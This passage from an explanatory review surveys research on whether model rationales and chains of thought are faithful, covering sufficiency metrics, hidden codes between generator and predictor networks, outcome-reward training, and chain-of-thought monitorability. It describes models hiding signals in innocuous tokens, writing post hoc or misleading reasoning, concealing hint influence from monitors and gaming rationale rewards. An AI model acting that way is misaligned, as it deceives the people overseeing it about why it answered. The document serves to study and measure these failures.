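comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the rationale))

where p is the probability the model gives to the answer it chose for the full text. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose a model gives the review "Friendly staff, spotless room and a superb breakfast" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the rationale is "spotless room". If the probability from those two words alone is 0.90, their sufficiency is 1 − (0.95 − 0.90) = 0.95. If the probability from the rest of the review is also 0.90, their comprehensiveness is only 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, because "friendly staff" and "superb breakfast" also indicate a positive review. Adding those phrases to the rationale leaves only "and a" outside it. If the probability from "and a" is 0.55, comprehensiveness rises to 0.40.

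The model would probably also give 55% for an empty text, so no rationale could score above 0.40 for comprehensiveness. Carton and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score against the empty text. An empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.60, so "spotless room" scores (0.95 − 0.60) ÷ 0.40 = 0.88 for sufficiency and 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 0.13 for comprehensiveness. The correction can matter a lot. One of their models, which looked for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, predicted "no attack" for an empty comment, so an empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.97 on one harmless comment.

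Researchers still use both measures, but many leave out the "1 −" in sufficiency, so a lower score is better. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses that version to test language models that predict the results of clinical trials and quote up to five passages from the trial's protocol as evidence. It compares the quoted passages with the same number of random passages of the same length. When the models estimated how many patients a trial would enrol, the quoted passages did nearly twice as well as the random ones. This is evidence that the estimates depended on the quoted passages, although random text is a weak baseline.

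### How people's own rationales score

Many studies treat the words that people would select as the correct rationale. Carton and colleagues checked this assumption by scoring human rationales in six datasets, and the scores were often poor. In one case, people were asked to mark the evidence that an album came out in 1997. They left out the album's title, and the words they marked had a sufficiency score of 0.005.

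More accurate models did not agree better with people on sufficiency. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was the most accurate of the four kinds of model tested, but in five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or a random forest. Comprehensiveness scores, by contrast, were higher for the stronger models.

Scores may be low partly because RoBERTa was trained on whole texts and reacts oddly to fragments. A low score would then be weak evidence about whether the model used the words people chose. Carton and colleagues recommend also training a model on the rationales alone, to test whether the words contain enough information once the model is used to reading fragments. In other cases, a low score reflects a flaw in the model. For example, people correctly marked "sits" and "laying" as the words that contradict each other in two sentences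 about a man on a couch, but the score was 0.002 because the model hadn't learned the contradiction.

### What the predictor's limited view guarantees

With a separate generator and predictor, the words the generator leaves out contribute nothing to the predictor's calculation. This guarantee is stronger than any LIME or SHAP can give, and it holds in every case without testing. This makes the design appealing in medicine. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that reads scan reports of patients with Crohn's disease.

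The guarantee doesn't cover why the generator selected those words. Anything in the input can affect the selection, because the generator reads all of it. Suppose a lender's generator selects "debt payments take 55% of income" for applicants from one postcode and "six years in the same job" for applicants from another. The predictor refuses the first group and approves the second. The predictor never receives the postcode, and each letter correctly gives the only fact it used, but two people with identical finances get different decisions because of where they live. As with a concept bottleneck, only the last step is open to inspection.

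### How the two networks can settle on a code

The generator can also signal the answer to the predictor with unrelated words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives an example in which the generator selects the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor then needs only the word's position to classify the text. The rationale is short and sufficient, but it doesn't explain why the text is negative or positive. In the example from *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), the generator selects a comma for one class and a full stop for the other.

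This happens in practice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, show a beer review that complains of "stale cereal grains". The model correctly predicted a negative rating for smell, and its whole rationale was a hyphen. Such a code can develop in three steps:

1. Early in training, the generator happens to select hyphens more often in negative reviews.
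2. The predictor learns that a hyphen means a negative review.
3. Selecting a hyphen in negative reviews now lowers the cost, so the generator does it more.

To follow the code, the generator must be able to identify negative reviews, which it can learn to do because it reads the whole text.

One way to detect a code is to test how well the words the generator did not select predict the rating. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* trained an extra network to do this. In one version of the model, the generator first predicted the rating and then selected words to fit that prediction. This version was 87.0% accurate, compared with 87.1% for a network given the full text. But the extra network was 85.8% accurate using only the unselected words, so nearly all the evidence was still outside the rationale.

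The remedy was to train the generator against that extra network, rewarding it when the unselected words were hard to predict the answer from. Accuracy dropped slightly to 85.3%, while accuracy from the unselected words fell to 73.6%. People who read only the unselected words said there was too little to judge by in 54% of cases, compared with 43.5% for the original design of Lei and colleagues.

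*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied how easily a predictor learns from meaningless words. A generator selected 10% of each review at random, and the predictor still reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews. Another predictor, trained on full reviews, scored only about 58% on the same random words, so the words contained little real information about the rating. The first predictor had learned accidental patterns, and it did badly on new reviews. A code is harder to detect by testing on new reviews, because the generator keeps using it on them.

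On hotel reviews, the standard design predicted the service rating with 97.5% accuracy, but only about a third of the words it selected were among those people had marked as relevant. Liu and colleagues then added a third network that searches for words that mislead the predictor, and they trained the predictor to give even odds on such words. The rationales improved while accuracy hardly changed, at 97.0%. Their overlap with the words people had marked rose from 33.5 to 47.1 out of 100, measured by F1, which combines the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the model selected.

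Dai and Goebel reject overlap with human choices as a standard. They argue that if a model predicts cancer from the name of the hospital on a report, the hospital's name is the right rationale, and readers can see from it that they shouldn't rely on the prediction. They prefer to measure accuracy for a fixed share of the words. Their example is good, but the hyphen would score perfectly on their measure, and they concede that hidden codes remain possible. They expect a teacher whose rationales have been checked to make such codes less likely in the smaller model. Testing the unselected words avoids relying on human choices and can expose a code, but it also penalises a genuine rationale like "spotless room" when the rest of the review makes the same point.

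### Free-text rationales and e-SNLI

A rationale made of words selected from the input can't supply a fact or a step of reasoning that the input leaves out. For example, in one description of a scene, a child laughs in a swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind her. In another, a young mother plays with her daughter in a swing. If the first description is true, the second might or might not be, because the woman needn't be the child's mother. No selection of words from the two descriptions states this reason.

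This example comes from e-SNLI, a dataset of about 549,000 training examples in which people explained such judgements in their own words. Each example is a pair of sentences, labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Another dataset, CoS-E, has explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The correct option is "have fun", and the explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time.

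### Explaining before, after or together with the answer

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) uses these datasets to compare ways of combining an answer with a written explanation. Its models are all based on the 220-million-parameter version of the language model T5.

In an explain-first design, one network writes an explanation and a separate network answers from it without seeing the question. This has the same guarantee as selected rationales, but it works less well because an explanation usually supplements the question rather than replacing it. For example, someone who reads only that a hamburger with friends indicates a good time has to guess the question. Even with explanations written by people, accuracy on CoS-E was 84.8% from the explanation alone and 90.4% with the question as well. On a newer version with five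 options instead of three, the figures were 68.6% and 80.8%. The gap was only one point on e-SNLI, where people were told to write explanations that made sense on their own.

The network that generates the explanation has to work out the answer, at least implicitly, before it can justify it, but it trains only on explanations. The table shows a network's accuracy, in percent, when it answers using explanations from different sources.

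| Who wrote the explanation | e-SNLI | CoS-E, three options | CoS-E, five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.7 | 84.8 | 68.6 |
| A model that also gives the answer | 90.5 | 62.0 | 53.2 |
| A model that only explains | 89.1 | 53.5 | 45.5 |

The wording of the explanations may partly explain the high scores on e-SNLI. An explanation of the form "woman does not imply mother" suggests the label "neutral" to someone who has seen neither sentence. A pair of networks could use such phrases much as the generator used the hyphen, and this would be far harder to spot because the phrases read like a normal explanation.

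A predict-first design answers the question in the ordinary way, and then a network given both the question and the answer writes the explanation. The explanation can't reduce accuracy, because the answer comes before it. For the same reason the explanation is post hoc, and a network trained this way may explain a wrong answer just as fluently. Wiegreffe and colleagues mention a variant that uses this ability to write one explanation for each possible label. Another network then uses these explanations to choose a label.

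A joint design trains one network to produce both the answer and the explanation. It was the most common design for free-text rationales at the time, and it was more accurate than the explain-first design while using half the parameters. In the joint models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested, the answer came first, so the explanation couldn't influence it. When the explanation comes first, as in a chain of thought, the answer can depend on it but doesn't have to.

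None of these models generated very good explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave a network both the question and an explanation, and compared its accuracy with that of a network given only the question. Explanations written by people raised accuracy on CoS-E by about 20 points. Explanations from the joint model lowered it by about 6 points, and those from the explain-first model lowered it by about 12.

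### Testing whether a joint model's label and rationale are linked

A model trained to produce both labels and explanations might learn these as two unrelated skills, in which case its explanations would reveal nothing about its labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests to check for this problem.

The first test adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input. If the label and the explanation come from a shared process, they should break down at about the same level of noise. On the hamburger question, both held up to a noise variance of 15. At 20, the model no longer gave a valid label, and its explanation was that "a hamburger is a hamburger". The same pattern held across the datasets.

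The other experiment tests whether the label and the explanation depend on the same input words. The researchers used the network's gradient to find the words that most affected the label, removed them from the data, and retrained the model. This worsened the model's explanations more than removing random words did. Removing the words that most affected the explanation likewise made the labels less accurate.

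Wiegreffe and colleagues say that passing both tests is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, which isn't how it found the answer. Deleting "36" from the question, or adding enough noise, would still spoil both the sum and the description. The tests can show that two outputs depend on the same input, but different computations may have produced them.

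### Whether rationales help readers find the right answer

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people to answer a question, showed them a model's rationale, and asked again. Five people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The researchers labelled a rationale "useful" if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, "not useful" if the answer was wrong after people read it, and "unsure" if the answer was right both times. The rationales came from GPT-3 and two smaller T5 models.

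On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps, 18% of rationales were classed as useful, 35% as not useful and 47% as "unsure". On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the figures were 15%, 55% and 30%. These percentages slightly understate how useful the rationales were. A rationale could count as useful only if people had started with a wrong answer, which they did on at most 53% of the StrategyQA questions. On those questions, the rationale led them to the right answer at least a third of the time.

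Joshi and colleagues describe many of the "not useful" rationales as misleading. Some clearly were. When asked whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins, a model wrote that the two had recorded together and that Atkins was known as a good friend, but the correct answer is no. However, the category also includes rationales shown to people who were already wrong and stayed wrong, so 35% is an upper limit on how often rationales misled people.

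Whether a model answered a question correctly was almost unrelated to whether its rationale was useful. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1, the association was 0.04 for StrategyQA and 0.02 for OpenBookQA. The smaller T5 model was the most accurate on StrategyQA, at 67%, but it also had the highest share of rationales that were not useful, at 44%. GPT-3 was right 60% of the time, but only 26% of its rationales were not useful. Ranking models by accuracy can therefore be the wrong way to choose one whose explanations people will read, though the comparison can't show that accuracy harms rationales, because the three models also differ in size and training.

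Usefulness is also a limited standard, because a rationale containing a false statement can still lead readers to the right answer. One rationale helped people see that Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, even though the start date it gave for the movement, the late 1600s, was about two centuries too early.

Joshi and colleagues also found that useful rationales tend to help people answer related questions, such as a rephrasing of the original or a question with the opposite answer. They used language models to simulate this effect and trained the smaller T5 model to write rationales that scored well in the simulation. The share of useful rationales rose from 15% to 17%, the share that were not useful fell from 44% to 40%, and accuracy fell from 67% to 65%.

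### Rewarding quality as well as accuracy

Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, tried to improve rationales directly. Their method, MaRio, starts with a small T5 model that has learned from explanations by GPT-3. The model writes a rationale followed by an answer, and programs score each attempt on four things:

- plausibility, which here means whether the rationale makes sense by itself
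- consistency, or how much the rationale helps another model give the correct answer
- diversity, which is high when the text doesn't repeat itself
- whether the model's own answer is correct.

Training labels each attempt with markers showing how well it scored. The model learns which text goes with which markers, and users then ask it for text with the markers for the highest scores.

The researchers compared MaRio with a model trained only for accuracy. To train that model, they kept only the rationales that had led to a correct answer and trained it again on those, which is a simple form of outcome reward. On OpenBookQA, the two models were about equally accurate, at 66.1% for MaRio and 65.9% for the other model, but people preferred MaRio's rationale for 70% of the questions and the other model's for 23%. On StrategyQA, MaRio was more accurate, at 65.1% compared with 61.6%, so the extra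 rewards did not necessarily reduce accuracy.

Because MaRio also rewards correct answers, this compares training for accuracy alone with training for both accuracy and rationale quality. It shows that two models can be equally accurate and give very different rationales. It doesn't show that MaRio's rationales are more faithful, because the people who judged them saw the question and the correct answer, not the model's computation, and the consistency score measures how much a rationale supports the correct answer even when the model gives a different one.

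Scores of this kind are also easy to exploit. Ramnath and colleagues rewarded factual correctness, as judged by another language model. Asked whether snow leopards can swim, their model stated twice that the snow leopard is a cat, which is true but doesn't help answer the question. Adding a reward for varied wording stopped the repetition, but the model then wrote incomplete rationales. Asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it defined hypothermia without mentioning Venus.

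Some later methods reward faithfulness itself. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes one called DRiFT, which rewards accuracy and faithfulness together, and another called FaithLM, which tests an explanation by giving the model a contrary one. Because researchers can measure faithfulness only indirectly, a model trained with these methods can learn to score well on the measure without being faithful. Explanations can still be informative about a model even if it hasn't been perfectly trained for faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from every model tested helped other models predict that model's behaviour.

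## How rewarding correct answers affects the written reasoning

An outcome reward, like the one Ramnath and colleagues used for their comparison model, is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Outcome rewards are now a standard way to teach language models to reason. They usually raise accuracy, but the chain of thought may become clearer, vaguer or irrelevant to the answer during training, because the reward doesn't depend on it.

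### From STaR to reinforcement learning

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues described an early version of the training loop in *STaR* (2022):

1. A language model reads a few worked examples, then writes a chain of thought and an answer for every training question.
2. A program checks the answers and discards the attempts that were wrong.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the researchers add the correct answer to the prompt, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it.
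4. The researchers train the model on all the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and use the result for the next round.

On the everyday questions used in CoS-E, a 6-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained on answers alone. Without step 3, in which the model is given the correct answer before it writes its reasoning, it reached 68.8%. Some of the improvement therefore came from training on post hoc reasoning.

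Current methods also learn from the wrong attempts. The model writes several attempts at the same question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then compares each attempt with the others in its group. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, give the formula as

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

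Training makes every word of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way. The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where "verifiable" refers to the answer and not to the reasoning.

### One problem, four attempts

Suppose pens cost $2 for three, and the question is how much 12 pens cost. A model writes four attempts:

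- "12 ÷ 3 = 4, and 4 × 2 = 8." Answer: 8.
- "12 ÷ 2 = 6, and 6 + 2 = 8." Answer: 8.
- "12 ÷ 3 = 5, and 5 × 2 = 10." Answer: 8.
- "12 ÷ 3 = 4, and 4 × 2 = 6." Answer: 6.

The reasoning in the first attempt is sound. The second uses a wrong method that happens to give the right number. In the third, the network found 8 another way, and its answer does not depend on the text. These three attempts each receive a reward of 1, and the fourth receives 0. The group average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the three correct attempts each have an advantage of 0.58 and the fourth has −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the two bad chains as much as the sound one. It discourages the fourth attempt most strongly, including its correct first step.

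Over many questions, rewarding correct answers discourages a wrong method, such as one that prices 24 pens at $14 instead of $16. But the reward can't correct text that has no effect on the answer, because the model receives the same reward whatever the text says. It is also less effective on questions with few possible answers, since a bad method produces the right answer to a yes-or-no question about half the time.

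### Cutting off, altering and replacing the reasoning

It is often impossible to tell from a chain of thought whether the answer depended on it. Researchers therefore change the text and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), used four such tests. With the pens, they would work like this:

- Early answering. Stop the model after "12 ÷ 3 = 4" and make it answer at once. If it already says 8, it may not need the rest.
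- Adding a mistake. Change the first step to "12 ÷ 3 = 5" and let the model continue. An answer of 10 means that the model followed the mistake.
- Filler. Replace the reasoning with a row of dots, to check whether the model benefits only from the extra computation that comes with a longer text.
- Rewording. Express the same steps in other words, to check whether the exact phrasing carries hidden information.

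Researchers often repeat the first two tests at several points in the reasoning and average the results. If a model gives its final answer in 50% of cases after a quarter of the reasoning, 70% after half and 90% after three quarters, the average shortfall from 100% is 30 percentage points, a score of 0.30. A score near 0 means the model settled on its answer almost from the start.

These tests measure whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, which is only part of faithfulness. A chain of thought that the model didn't need could still correctly describe what the network did. Even when the answer does depend on the text, the text may leave out other influences, such as a hint in the prompt. The mistake test is also ambiguous, because a model that notices the error and corrects it gives the same answer as one that ignores the text.

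### Model size, accuracy and difficulty

Lanham and colleagues found that how much models relied on their reasoning varied widely between tasks. For a 175-billion-parameter model, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. They also measured how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On most tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model relied on its reasoning more than smaller or larger ones did.

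In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham and colleagues (2024) reproduced this pattern in other model families under some conditions, but doubted that it reflected faithfulness. Small models often favour one answer letter, so they pick the same option with or without reasoning. After the researchers corrected for this bias, small models no longer looked so unfaithful, and the faithfulness measure closely followed accuracy (R² = 0.74).

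High accuracy limits how often removing the reasoning can change a model's answer. If a model is right 95% of the time both with and without reasoning, its two answers must match on at least 90% of questions, because at most 10% can have an error in either answer. A model that is right only half the time has no such minimum. The accurate model may have little need for its reasoning, but this isn't evidence that it describes its own computation less accurately.

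*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, September 2026) examines the effect of difficulty more directly. Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer, with its ordinary accuracy in brackets, both in percent. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MMLU covers academic subjects, and BBH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

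| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

The corrupted steps were numbers on GSM8K and false statements on the other two, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Jia and Mu therefore ran matched tests on Gemma. Changing a number misled it in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task from BBH. Within MMLU, where the format stays the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

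The BBH figure of 44% for Gemma is probably too high, because the scoring program misread some correct answers. People who checked a random sample put the rate at 24%, which is still above the 15% they found for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K.

Jia and Mu measure difficulty by the model's own accuracy, so they can't fully separate a hard task from a weak model. Either way, a chain of thought is most likely to affect the answer when the question is near the limit of what the model can do. When the model answers an easy question correctly, it may not have used the reasoning it wrote.

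The DeepSeek model is an exception to the pattern. It rarely followed the corrupted step, even on tasks where it was usually wrong. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning, which they say taught the model to check its work. Any such effect would be indirect, since this small model learned by imitating text from R1, which was trained on outcome rewards.

### When outcome training weakens the link

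Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested reasoning before and after training with outcome rewards. They used two measures. The first, causal importance, cuts the reasoning off after every token:

causal importance = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer given only the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T is its probability given all the reasoning tokens. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are and is 0 when they are equal. If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.95 before writing any reasoning, and that probability never changes, causal importance is 0.

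Their other measure, sufficiency, resembles the one for selected rationales but uses a second model as the reader. A program removes the final answer from the reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini answers from what remains, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if the two answers match. "12 ÷ 3 = 4, and 4 × 2" would pass, while "find the number of groups and multiply by the price" would not. Sufficient reasoning isn't always sound, since the wrong method "12 ÷ 2 = 6, and 6 + 2" would probably pass as well.

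The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with no earlier training of this kind, separately on 40 tasks such as geometry problems, puzzles and rearranging tables of numbers. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On one matrix-manipulation task, for instance, the model learned shortcuts and its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

They then trained the same model to answer directly, without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the direct version was about 5 points more accurate on average. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the reasoning version was 18 points more accurate. This supports the view that low scores reflect reasoning the model doesn't need, not just a flaw in the measures.

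Outcome training weakened reasoning on only some tasks. Both measures reliably rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and tasks that started with high scores tended to keep them. The reward seems largely to build on the kind of reasoning the model starts with.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested 12 finished reasoning models on 7,186 problems. They planted a flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning and let it continue. To count as faithful, a response had to meet two conditions:

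- The reasoning and the answer had to agree, both with and without the planted argument. The model could reject the argument, but only by pointing out what was wrong with it.
- The planted argument had to change either the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

By this definition, 49.7% of responses were unfaithful. The most common failure was inconsistency after the planted argument, for example when a model followed the flawed steps and then gave the correct answer without explanation. Only 24% of responses on code and 28% on maths were faithful, compared with 70% on legal questions.

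To study training, the researchers compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models. Supervised training here means imitating worked examples. The table shows the percentage of faithful responses.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Supervised only | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Outcome rewards only | 58.7 | not tested |
| Supervised, then outcome rewards | 46.3 | 50.9 |

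Adding outcome rewards after supervised training lowered the score by 14 points in MiMo and 10 in Olmo. Outcome rewards alone barely changed MiMo's score, so they don't always lower it. But that comparison is less reliable, because the test uses only problems where the planted argument contradicts the model's own conclusion. These made up 69% of problems for the base MiMo model but 54% for the one trained on outcome rewards alone.

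The second condition is also a problem. As the formula is written, a model that openly points out the flaw and returns to its original answer fails, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. If outcome training makes models better at catching mistakes, some of the fall in the score could reflect that improvement. Silent corrections are a problem for readers, but they show that the text is incomplete, not that training has made the model worse at reasoning.

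### Gains under some training data

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, reached a more favourable result with a different test. They put a hint in the prompt and asked whether another model, the monitor, could tell from the chain of thought when the hint had influenced the answer. Their score for this, which they call monitorability, is

share of influenced answers that the monitor flags × share of other answers that it clears

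A monitor that flags 70% of the first group and clears 90% of the second gives a score of 0.63.

Researchers trained two small models that could already write long chains of thought, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Monitorability often rose early in training, though nothing rewarded it directly. Averaged over both models, the best score in the first 300 steps was above the starting score by 0.17 with instruction-following data (requests whose requirements a program can check), 0.11 with maths and 0.06 with science. Taking the best score from several checkpoints exaggerates the gains somewhat, because some checkpoints will score well by chance. Later training added little, and with maths the best score after step 300 was 0.04 below the earlier peak.

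The effect on monitorability depended heavily on the training data. Training on science alone lowered Qwen3-4B's monitorability slightly on science questions and much more on code. But adding 600 steps of instruction-following data after mixed training raised the peak score from 0.542 to 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.420 to 0.566 for the smaller model. Hard training questions helped the smaller model less than easy ones, with a final average of 0.21 for hard questions and 0.39 for easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that rarely earns a reward has little to learn from.

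Higher monitorability did not clearly mean greater reliance on the reasoning. In the more monitorable versions, the answer tended to attend more to the prompt and less to the chain of thought. But attention is weak evidence of what a network uses, and another test suggested greater reliance. When the researchers swapped the conclusion at the end of the reasoning, the more monitorable versions of Qwen3-4B were generally more likely to change their answer to match. This link was less consistent in the smaller model.

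### Correct answers with unfaithful reasoning

If faithful reasoning usually accompanied correct answers, developers could train only for accuracy and expect faithfulness to follow. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts read chains of thought from four language models and marked signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or reasoning that only justifies an answer already chosen.

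| | Judged faithful | Judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

About 23% of the correct answers came with unfaithful reasoning, compared with 52% of the wrong ones. So accuracy and faithfulness are related here, but not closely enough to use one as a measure of the other. On algebra problems, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than LLaMA3.1-8B (88.6% vs. 75.3%), but more of its reasoning was unfaithful (26% vs. 22%).

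Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between accuracy and faithfulness across models and tasks, after adjusting for general differences between the models and between the tasks. This is consistent with no relation. However, the two studies measure different things. Readers can spot a gap in an argument, and may look harder for one when the answer is wrong, but they can't tell when a fluent explanation describes a method the network didn't use.

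The same limit affects how Shen and colleagues rate automatic tests. Early answering matched the experts' judgments poorly, scoring an F1 of 11 to 63 out of 100, while a language model that judged the whole chain of thought scored 42 to 79. The judging model has an advantage because it reads the same text as the experts and looks for similar signs. Early answering's results may differ from the experts' judgments because it measures how much the answer depends on the text, and the experts couldn't see that dependence.

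### Why the studies disagree

A single response can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours option C, and the model writes "The professor says C, which seems right" and answers C. A monitor would notice the hint, so the response counts as monitorable. But the model probably settled on C before writing anything, so the causal importance of its written reasoning is close to zero. The response would also fail RFEval if someone inserted an argument for option B and the model went back to C without comment. Outcome training could make such responses more common, in which case one study would report a gain and the other two a loss.

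The models also had different starting points. Yu and colleagues trained a model that had little practice at long reasoning, on one narrow task at a time. Xiong and colleagues began with models that already reasoned at length and trained them on broader data. Han and colleagues compared finished models that differed in training data as well as type of reward. Shen and colleagues did not study the effect of training. The results are consistent with outcome rewards having no fixed effect on faithfulness, and they show that better answers do not guarantee more faithful reasoning.

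### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Since an outcome reward puts no direct value on the reasoning, several groups have added a reward that does. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, call their method REMUL. A "speaker" model writes its reasoning, and a program cuts it off at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three "listener" models continue from each of these points. The speaker earns one point whenever a listener reaches the speaker's own answer, right or wrong, for a maximum of nine. (Prover-verifier games are a related method, in which a weaker model checks whether a solution is correct.)

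The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of reasoning problems. "Admits hint" is the percentage of cases where the model credited a hint that had changed its answer. The last column is the early-answering score, which is higher when the answer relies more on the reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Admits hint | Early answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 0.429 |
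| Correct answers only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 0.389 |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.483 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8 | 63.7 | 0.428 |
| Admitting hints only | 46.4 | 78.4 | 0.389 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.462 |

Rewarding correct answers made the model more accurate but less faithful, and rewarding listener agreement did the opposite. Training on the sum of the two rewards made the model less accurate and less likely to admit using a hint than with no training. During this combined training, the agreement reward rose while the correctness reward stalled.

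The conflict may come partly from how the researchers combined the rewards. As published, the formula gives up to nine points for agreement but only three for a correct answer. A wrong answer that every listener shares earns nine points, while a correct answer with four matches out of nine earns seven. Listeners also see the question, so when a wrong answer is tempting, they may agree with the speaker whatever it writes.

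REMUL trains for the two goals separately. Reinforcement learning first rewards listener agreement, then supervised training on only the words of the correct answer adjusts a small set of added weights. This method kept over half the gain in hint admission and also raised accuracy. The row for admitting hints shows the danger of rewarding a test directly, because the model became much better at mentioning hints but relied less on its reasoning and became less accurate.

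Yu and colleagues found less conflict when they simply added their own measures to the outcome reward:

reward = score for the answer + causal importance (or sufficiency)

Accuracy stayed close to its level with outcome rewards alone, and rewarding either measure generally raised the other. A model can cheat on sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, so that a reader no longer needs to see the question. When the researchers deleted restatements of the question before scoring, most of the improvement remained. The added rewards didn't reliably raise accuracy on tasks the model could hardly do, because these rewards contain no information about how to solve the tasks.

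Training on examples first worked better for such tasks. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, the researchers first trained the model on reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, with the answers left out. With 64 examples per run, outcome training then raised causal importance to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65, compared with 0.05 and less than 0.1 without examples. Accuracy also ended higher, at 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples and about 30% with none. Outcome training can therefore improve all three measures if the model starts with useful reasoning.

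Gui and colleagues reward faithfulness in a different sense. Their method, FaithRL, is for questions that come with a set of documents, and it treats a step as faithful if the relevant documents support it. A correct answer earns y₀, the share of questions the model got wrong before training, and a wrong answer costs x₀, the share it got right. Saying "I don't know" to an answerable question earns nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile only when

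p × y₀ > (1 − p) × x₀, or p > x₀ ÷ (x₀ + y₀)

On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 54.1% of questions correctly and 32.8% incorrectly. Given those rates, it should answer only if its chance of being right is above 62%.

In FaithRL, a second model checks whether each step is supported. Training reinforces only the supported steps in an attempt with a positive advantage, and discourages only the unsupported steps in an attempt with a negative one. A similar check on the pen problem would avoid penalizing the correct first step of the failed attempt and would not reward the wrong method. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with FaithRL, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO produced no meaningful improvement. Average correctness on Llama was 84.3% with FaithRL and 80.7% with GRPO, but on Qwen it was slightly lower with FaithRL, at 82.4% compared with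 82.8%. FaithRL gave fewer wrong answers than GRPO on both models.

This method needs training data in which someone has marked the relevant evidence. It also doesn't test whether the answer depended on the supported steps, so a model could find the answer by a shortcut and then cite the right documents.

### A faithfulness reward that changed nothing

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tried rewarding a model for depending on its reasoning and found no benefit. The model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. A wrong decision earns 0 and a correct one earns 1, or 1.3 if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut off partway.

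The decisions' macro-F1, which gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, was 0.536 before training, 0.520 with a reward for accuracy alone and 0.549 with the bonus. These differences are too small to mean anything, because repeated runs with the same reward varied by more. The bonus also didn't increase the dependence it was meant to reward.

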